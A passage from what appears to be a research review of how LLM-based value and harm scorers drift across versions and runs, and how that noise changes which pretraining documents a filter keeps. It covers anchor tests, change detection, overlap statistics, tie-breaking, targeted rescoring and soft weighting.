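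An earlier attempt on Gemma went even worse because the anchors were poorly chosen. The old version had scored them all between 6 and 8, too narrow a range to show how the rest of the scale had moved. The fitted line, with a slope of 2.5 and an intercept of −11.67, turned an old score of 6 into 3.3 and an old score of 4 into −1.7.

### Testing a new version on an anchor set

An anchor set is a fixed group of documents that a developer rescores whenever the scorer may have changed. Zhang and Yang propose running a three-step test of about 200 calls on such a set before a new version scores anything that matters.

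1. Check for a collapse. If more than half of the anchors get the same score, or if the average scores of known good and bad anchors lie less than 0.30 standard deviations apart, reject the new version.
2. Compare the order. If Kendall's tau between the versions is lower than tau between repeated runs of either version, score all the documents again or keep the old version.
3. Compare decisions at the cutoff. If the versions disagree about more than 10% of the anchors, recalibrate.

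About 24 anchors were enough for working scorers if they included both good and bad documents. Zhang and Yang finalized the thresholds after seeing some of their results, so the open-model comparisons are not an independent test of those thresholds. They then applied the collapse and cutoff thresholds to the GPT and DeepSeek pairs, and the result for both was to recalibrate.

For the GPT pair, the second step would have led to a different decision. On the anchors, tau was 0.85 between the two snapshots, compared with 0.89 and 0.92 between repeated runs of each one. Recalibration cut disagreement at the cutoff from 32.7% to 19.1% of the pool, and some of the remaining disagreement is probably run noise. Recalibrating all the old scores would not have changed which documents a fixed-percentage filter keeps, because a rising curve preserves their ranking.

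Value scoring needs a different collapse check. A working harm scorer gives most web pages a 0, so a random anchor set would fail the first step. A developer could instead draw equal numbers of pages from each score level and compare the spread of the old and new scores. The set should also include the kinds of pages the scorer often gets wrong, such as chemical safety sheets and news reports that quote hate speech.

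The size of the set determines how small a shift it can detect. With $n$ anchors and $k$ runs per version, dividing the variance from the truncation test by $n$ and taking the square root gives the standard error of the average shift:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_\Delta^2 + 2\sigma_E^2/k}{n}}$$

Here $\sigma_\Delta^2$ describes the effect of the update rather than of a cut. With the run-noise variance of 0.27 used earlier and an invented value of 0.20 for $\sigma_\Delta^2$, 200 anchors and three runs give a standard error of 0.044 points, so a common shift of 0.1 points would be detectable. This takes 600 requests per version, and the developer has to make those for the old snapshot before the provider retires it.

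An average over anchors may misstate the shift in the whole corpus. In Zhang and Yang's tests, the anchors understated GPT's shift and overstated Gemma's. They recommend using a larger sample to check any result close to a threshold. For a harm filter, the developer should also weight the results for each score level by that level's share of the corpus, because a sample with equal numbers of pages at each level has a much higher proportion of harmful pages than the web does.

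When a new version is better but ranks the documents in a different order, the safest repair is to rescore them all. The new Gemma changed the order, but it agreed with the human reviewers more closely than any of the other five open models, with a rank correlation of 0.59 against 0.29 to 0.35. Rejecting it to preserve the old order would have meant keeping a worse scorer.

A developer with a smaller budget can rescore only part of the corpus. On Qwen, recalibration with 40 anchors raised the F1 overlap between the estimated and actual new top 30% from 0.78 to 0.83. Combining recalibrated scores with new scores for 80 to 150 proposals raised it to 0.90–0.94. But those new scores covered a large fraction of a pool of at most 300 proposals, so the same gain on a web corpus could require far more scoring.

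The riskiest practice is to switch scorer versions partway through a job and treat all the scores as equivalent. Some pages would then face a stricter filter than others. *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* gives an extreme example in which three versions of a ChatGPT-based judge gave the same eight saved outputs average scores of 0, 8 and 10 out of 10. The judge's prompt seems to have changed rather than the model, so developers should record the version of both with every score.

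### Detecting changes nobody announced

Some changes reach users without a new model name. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks. Pinning the snapshot wouldn't have prevented this, because the faults weren't in the weights. A reseller may also serve a different model from the one requested, and *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) offers a low-cost test for this.

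Scoring an anchor set every day would reveal changes that affect value scores, but much cheaper tests can show whether anything has changed at all. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and request one output token along with the logarithms of the most likely tokens' probabilities. These values vary slightly between identical requests, so the test compares averages from two periods:

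$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Here $\bar{a}_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar{a}_i^{(2)}$ are the average log probabilities of token $i$ in the two periods, and $m$ is the number of tokens. The researchers then shuffle all the responses into two random groups many times and recalculate $S$ each time. If the original value is larger than nearly all the shuffled values, the service has probably changed.

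They tested the method on 290 altered copies of five small open models and found that it could detect a single step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1's prices, an hourly check would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $332 for repeating a short algebra test and $146 for comparing longer responses. They also monitored 189 live endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. Likely changes ranged from about 0.8 per endpoint per year at Chutes to 2.2 at Fireworks. The test can't tell new weights from new serving software. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the probabilities it needs.

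The 2026 method by Chauvin and colleagues uses only the output text. It looks for prompts where the model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied, because a tiny change in the model can then change the answer. Under the temperature formula, two tokens with equal logits each appear half the time at a temperature of 0.01. If an update moves their logits apart by 0.02, one appears 88% of the time. At a temperature of 1, the same update would change the split from 50% to 50.5%. If one token's logit had already been a full point higher, the update would have no visible effect at either temperature.

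The researchers find such prompts by sending random ones three times each at the lowest available temperature and keeping those that produce more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the commercial services they tested. Later, they resend the selected prompts and compare how often each answer appears. They demonstrated the method on 131 endpoints from 34 providers. It costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier methods that use only the output.

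An alarm from either test doesn't show that value scores have changed, because the test prompts have nothing to do with values. To find out, the developer has to score the anchors again and compare any difference with ordinary retest noise. The tests can also miss a change. If a provider tightens its safety classifier, the service may start refusing to score violent pages but respond to a harmless one-letter prompt as before. Developers should therefore track both the anchors' scores and how many anchors at each harm level return no score.

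## How unstable scores change which documents are kept

A developer who scores the same corpus twice with the same model and rubric can end up keeping different documents. How much the two sets differ depends on how much scores vary between runs and on how small a share the developer keeps. Many pipelines rank documents by score and keep the top share, a method that *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes as widely used for quality filtering.

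### How much two selections overlap

Suppose the scores follow a bell curve, rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let $r$ be the correlation between two runs over the same documents, which equals the ICC of a single run in the simple model. Keeping the top share $q$ means keeping every document above a cutoff $t$, which is 1.28 for the top 10% and 0.52 for the top 30%. The overlap is the share of documents kept in the first run that the second run also keeps:

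$$O = \frac{P(X_1 > t,\ X_2 > t)}{q}$$

If $r$ is 1, both runs keep the same documents and the overlap is 1. As $r$ falls, the probability in the numerator falls too, at a rate equal to the joint density of the two scores at the point where both equal $t$. Adding up the losses between $r$ and 1 gives

$$O = 1 - \frac{1}{q}\int_r^1 \frac{1}{2\pi\sqrt{1-s^2}}\; e^{-t^2/(1+s)}\, ds$$

| Correlation between runs | Overlap, top 10% | Overlap, top 30% |
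|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.85 |

If scores from two runs have a correlation of 0.9, a developer who keeps the top 1,000 of 10,000 documents would replace about 311 of them after the second run. The overlap is lower for the top 10% because a larger share of the kept documents lie close to the cutoff. The table can also be used to estimate a correlation from measured turnover. Zhang and Yang measured 24% turnover in the top 30% between two runs of one Qwen model, which would correspond to a correlation of about 0.87.

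When $r$ is close to 1, the formula simplifies to

$$1 - O \approx \frac{\varphi(t)}{q}\sqrt{\frac{1-r}{\pi}}$$

where $\varphi(t)$ is the height of the bell curve at the cutoff. Turnover therefore shrinks with the square root of the noise variance, and halving it takes about four times as many runs. Averaging three runs raises a correlation of 0.90 to 0.96, but the overlap between two such selections is still only 0.81.

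Both selections in the table contain errors. A single run agrees better with the ideal selection, which is based on stable scores, than with another run, because only the single run's scores are noisy. When $r$ is 0.9, about 78% of the documents that one run keeps belong in the ideal top 10%.

Most changes happen near the cutoff. The next table shows the chance that a second run keeps a document, given its first score, when scores from the two runs have a correlation of 0.9 and each run keeps the top 10% of documents.

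| First score, in standard deviations from the cutoff | Chance that the second run keeps it |
|---|---|
| 1.0 above | 96% |
| 0.5 above | 77% |
| At the cutoff | 38% |
| 0.5 below | 9% |
| 1.0 below | 1% |

Nearly nine in ten of the documents that the second run drops had scored at most half a standard deviation above the cutoff in the first run. More than three-quarters of their replacements had scored at most that far below it.

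### Kept documents score lower the second time

A document exactly at the cutoff has a 38% chance, rather than 50%, of staying in the top 10% on a new run because of regression to the mean. High scores tend to be overestimates. Some documents get into the top 10% because one run happened to overrate them, and a new run is not expected to repeat that error.

In the bell-curve model, the kept documents average $\varphi(t)/q$ in the first run and $r$ times that in the second. On an invented quality scale with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, the top 10% average 67.5 in the run that selected them. In a second run, they average 65.8 if the correlation is 0.9, and 62.3 if it is 0.7. The second average is the fair estimate of the kept documents' quality, but a developer who rescores only those documents could mistake the drop for a change in the scorer.

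Regression to the mean also complicates comparisons with human raters. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) had people rate 100 web pages for educational value, using the same prompt as a Llama model. The human scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's, which the researchers attribute to the model's annotations. But they sampled pages evenly across the model's scores, so high-scoring pages were probably far more common in the sample than on the web. Some of those pages would have scored lower on any second rating, so regression to the mean may explain part of the gap.

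### Rare levels fill with false alarms

Random variation between runs does the most damage to rare categories. In a hypothetical example, suppose 5,000 of a million pages are severely harmful. In each run, the scorer flags 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, and its errors are independent between runs.

| Rule | Severe pages flagged | Other pages flagged | Share of flags that are right |
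|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 4,500 | 9,950 | 31% |
| Flag if either of two runs does | 4,950 | 19,800 | 20% |
| Flag only if both runs do | 4,050 | 100 | 98% |

A scorer that correctly classifies 99% of harmless pages still produces a flagged set that is two-thirds harmless. Requiring a second flag removes almost all the false alarms from this set, but it also removes 450 severe pages. The second run takes little compute because it only needs to score the 14,450 pages flagged in the first.

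A rule that flags a page if either reading flags it has the opposite effect. Maini and colleagues used this kind of rule when they kept the higher of two scorers' results.

Requiring a second flag works this well only if the errors are random. If half of the false alarms are pages that the scorer wrongly flags every time, about 5,000 of them remain after the second run, and only 45% of the remaining flags are correct. With an embedding classifier like the one Minder and colleagues used, all the false alarms would remain.

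### Ties at the cutoff

On a scale of 0 to 5, millions of documents have exactly the same score, which the bell-curve model doesn't account for. Suppose a developer wants to remove the most harmful 10% of the documents in the Dolma 3 pool. Levels 3 to 5 hold 4.7%, so the other 5.3% must come from level 2, which holds 8.2%. If the developer chooses among the level 2 documents at random because their scores are tied, two draws with different seeds will agree on only about 81% of all the removed documents, even if the scorer gives every document the same score each time.

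In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) had to deal with tied scores when they filtered Tulu 3, an open collection of about 939,000 examples for fine-tuning chatbots. As a comparison for their own method, they had Qwen 3 8B score every example with Maini and colleagues' harm rubric and removed the worst 20%. They broke ties at the cutoff with a seeded random draw, so that an example's position in the file wouldn't affect whether it was kept.

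Most of the selection may have come from the random draw. The judge removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of each of seven subsets, covering mathematics, code, science and tables. Reddy and colleagues take these nearly equal rates as a sign that the judge's scores reflect only surface content. A simpler explanation is that almost everything in those subsets scored 0 and the cutoff fell among the zeros, so the random draw removed about the same share of each subset. If so, only about 5% of the whole collection scored above 0, and nearly three-quarters of the removed examples were picked at random.

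The training results are compatible with this. Reddy and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on each version of the data and attacked them with harmful requests followed by an optimised string of text. Compared with removing 20% of the data at random, the judge's filter lowered the attack success rate by only 1 to 5 percentage points. Their own method, which removes examples that would push a model in the same direction as unsafe answers do, lowered it by 7 to 15 points.

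They also varied the share of examples that the judge removed for one Llama model. The success rate was 38% without filtering, 35% after removing 10% of the examples, 39% after removing 20% and 43% after removing 40%. They conclude that the judge finds little harmful data beyond the first 10%. If the estimate from the subsets is right, the judge stopped distinguishing between examples even earlier, at about 5%. The standard errors are 1.5 to 2.5 points, so the exact turning point is uncertain.

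A developer can avoid most ties by using fractional scores, such as the average of several runs or a probability-weighted score. Ali and colleagues trained small models that output continuous educational scores and set the cutoff at a percentile for each model. They chose percentiles because scorers based on Gemma gave higher scores than those based on Mistral or Llama but ranked documents similarly. A developer can also keep or remove all documents with the same score together and accept that the share removed won't be a round number.

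### Whether the trained model changes

The documents that replace 31% of the selection are nearly as good as the ones they replace. A selection's advantage is how far its average stable score is above the corpus mean. In the bell-curve model, one run's selection has $\sqrt{r}$ times the advantage of the ideal selection. With a correlation of $r = 0.9$, 22% of the documents one run keeps are not in the ideal selection, but the run loses only 5% of the advantage. With a correlation of 0.7, it loses 16%.

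Training experiments with redrawn samples also suggest that such swaps matter little. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) drew five random subsets of 8.5 billion tokens from each of three web corpora and trained a 400-million-parameter model on each subset. Models trained on subsets of the same corpus differed little in accuracy on ten benchmarks of knowledge and language.

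In larger models, repeating the document selection with new random seeds changed accuracy on the seven tasks used as selection targets by about as much as changing only the training seed, usually a few tenths of a percentage point. *Is More Data Worth the Cost?* (2026) found in a tiny model that differences between random subsets shrink quickly as the subsets grow.

These experiments measured capability, but a model's values may depend more on rare documents. Minder and colleagues provide some evidence on values. Their filtered model learned nothing from documents at harm level 3 or above, which made up 5.5% of the training tokens. In moral dilemmas, it still gave the highest priority to learning and creativity, as the unfiltered model did. Since removing all those documents left the top priorities unchanged, swapping a few near the cutoff would probably leave them unchanged too. But most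 of the documents their classifier flagged were harmless, so this was a weak test of removing harmful text.

A persistent shift in scores is more dangerous than run noise because its errors don't offset each other. If run noise removes a random 1% of a corpus, the model still trains on plenty of every kind of document. A scorer that wrongly flags all chemical safety sheets may remove less than 1% of the corpus but leave the model with no safety sheets at all. A small share of text can matter when it all concerns one subject. Tice and colleagues found that synthetic documents making up about 1% of the training tokens greatly reduced misaligned choices.

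Kim and colleagues tested DSIR, a selection method that favours documents whose short word sequences resemble a target set. On four tasks outside the target set, models trained on its selections did worse on average than models trained on random documents, at both model sizes and on both corpora. They attribute much of the poor performance on one of those tasks, predicting the last word of a passage, to a length bias in DSIR's document scores. Redrawing the sample with another seed wouldn't remove that bias.

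No published experiment seems to have scored the same documents several times and trained a separate model on each resulting selection, so the effect of run noise on a trained model's values is unmeasured. The case for tolerating run noise rests on the bell-curve calculation and on experiments that drew new random samples but did not rescore the documents.

### Where to spend extra runs

If a developer does want a more accurate selection, scoring every document again wastes most of the money, because few documents are close enough to the cutoff to change sides. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, tested one way to concentrate the runs. Their method gives the next run to the item with the largest value of

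$$\frac{\sigma_i^2}{n_i}$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is an estimate of the run-noise variance of item $i$ and $n_i$ is the number of runs it has had. The estimate is deliberately on the high side, so that the method doesn't neglect an item whose first few scores happened to agree.

A test of varying the number of runs per item used 1,000 chatbot responses and drew each run's score from 30 stored ratings of the response. For helpfulness scores from GPT-4.1 Nano, the largest error in any response's average was 0.27 points after 50,000 runs. When every response got the same number of runs, the largest error was 0.41 points after 50,000 runs and 0.29 after 100,000.

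The method halved the amount of scoring required, but the starting amount was very high. It began with about 20 runs of every item to estimate the variances, which would be impractical for a web corpus. It also aims to score every item accurately, whereas filtering only requires determining which side of the cutoff each document is on. If the cutoff is 3, a page whose scores vary between 4 and 5 needs no more runs.

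Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, instead use each run to update the probability that an item's long-run rate lies above a chosen level. In a filter, the rate would be the share of runs in which a page reaches the cutoff, and the level would be one half. Under their starting assumptions, a page that reaches the cutoff in three runs out of three has a 97% chance of a long-run rate above one half, and a page that reaches it in two out of three has a 71% chance. The next run would go to the second page, where it is more likely to change the decision.

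In a simulation with 100 chatbot responses scored from 1 to 5, this approach reached the same accuracy as cycling through all the items with 81% to 88% fewer runs. The task was to count the responses that a judge would give a 5 more than 75% of the time, and Kher and colleagues chose it partly because few responses were near that threshold. In a test of how often a model refused harmful requests, the approach saved no runs at a threshold of 95%, because nearly all the requests had almost the same refusal rate.

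Two requests in that test were repeated so often that the researchers had to generate 200 more responses to each. A developer should therefore limit the number of runs per page, since a page exactly at the threshold can use up all the available runs. Adaptive methods also work poorly at temperature zero, where repeats may show almost nothing about an item's variance, as *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) points out.

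A simpler plan, which needs no algorithm, is to score every page once and then rescore only those near the cutoff. The table compares the options for a million pages at one cent per run, the upper end of the price range that Saha and colleagues give. It assumes the bell-curve model with a correlation of 0.9 and a cutoff that keeps the top 10%. "Near" means within half a standard deviation of the cutoff, which covers 18% of the pages.

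| Plan | Cost | Kept pages that belong in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One run of every page | $10,000 | 78% |
| Three runs of every page | $30,000 | 87% |
| One run of every page, two more near the cutoff | $13,600 | 87% |
| One run of every page, eleven more near the cutoff | $29,800 | about 93% |

Rescoring only the pages near the cutoff gives almost the same result as scoring every page three times, with less than half the compute. On a whole-number harm scale with a cutoff at 3, these would be the pages at levels 2 and 3, about 11% of the Dolma 3 pool. The extra runs should cover both sides of the cutoff, because rescoring only the flagged pages can remove false alarms but can't find harmful pages that the first run missed.

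In all these percentages, a page counts as correct if it matches the scorer's own stable score. A developer could also try to reduce persistent shifts by using a different wording or a better model for the second reading.

### Weights instead of a cutoff

A developer can also lower a page's training weight gradually as its harm score rises. Suppose pages that score 2 or less get full weight, those that score 4 or more get none, and the weight falls linearly in between. If a page's average score rises from 2.9 to 3.1, its weight falls from 0.55 to 0.45. With a hard cutoff at 3, the same change would take the page from fully included to removed.

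A page's weight can set how often it appears in training or how much its tokens count towards the training loss. Minder and colleagues used the second method to build their filtered model, keeping the harmful documents in the training data but giving their tokens zero weight. A fractional weight would work the same way.

In *If It's Nice, Do It Twice*, Young (2026) argues for weighting documents because many borderline ones contain both harmful and useful material, and a lower weight preserves some of the useful part. Young proposes basing each weight on how often a model prefers the document to others, but reports no experiments. *AutoData* (2026) includes a related method in a selection recipe developed by an AI agent. The recipe picks half of its documents at random and the rest by score after adding random noise, so documents just below the cutoff have some chance of being selected. It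 scores features such as length and word variety, not values.

Weights require no extra runs, but they let some harmful text through. A million pages with a score of 3.5 would count as much as 250,000 pages at full weight. Weights also reduce the effect of a persistent shift in scores without correcting it. If a scorer wrongly raises every chemical safety sheet from 2 to 3, these weights halve the sheets' influence, whereas a hard cutoff removes them all.
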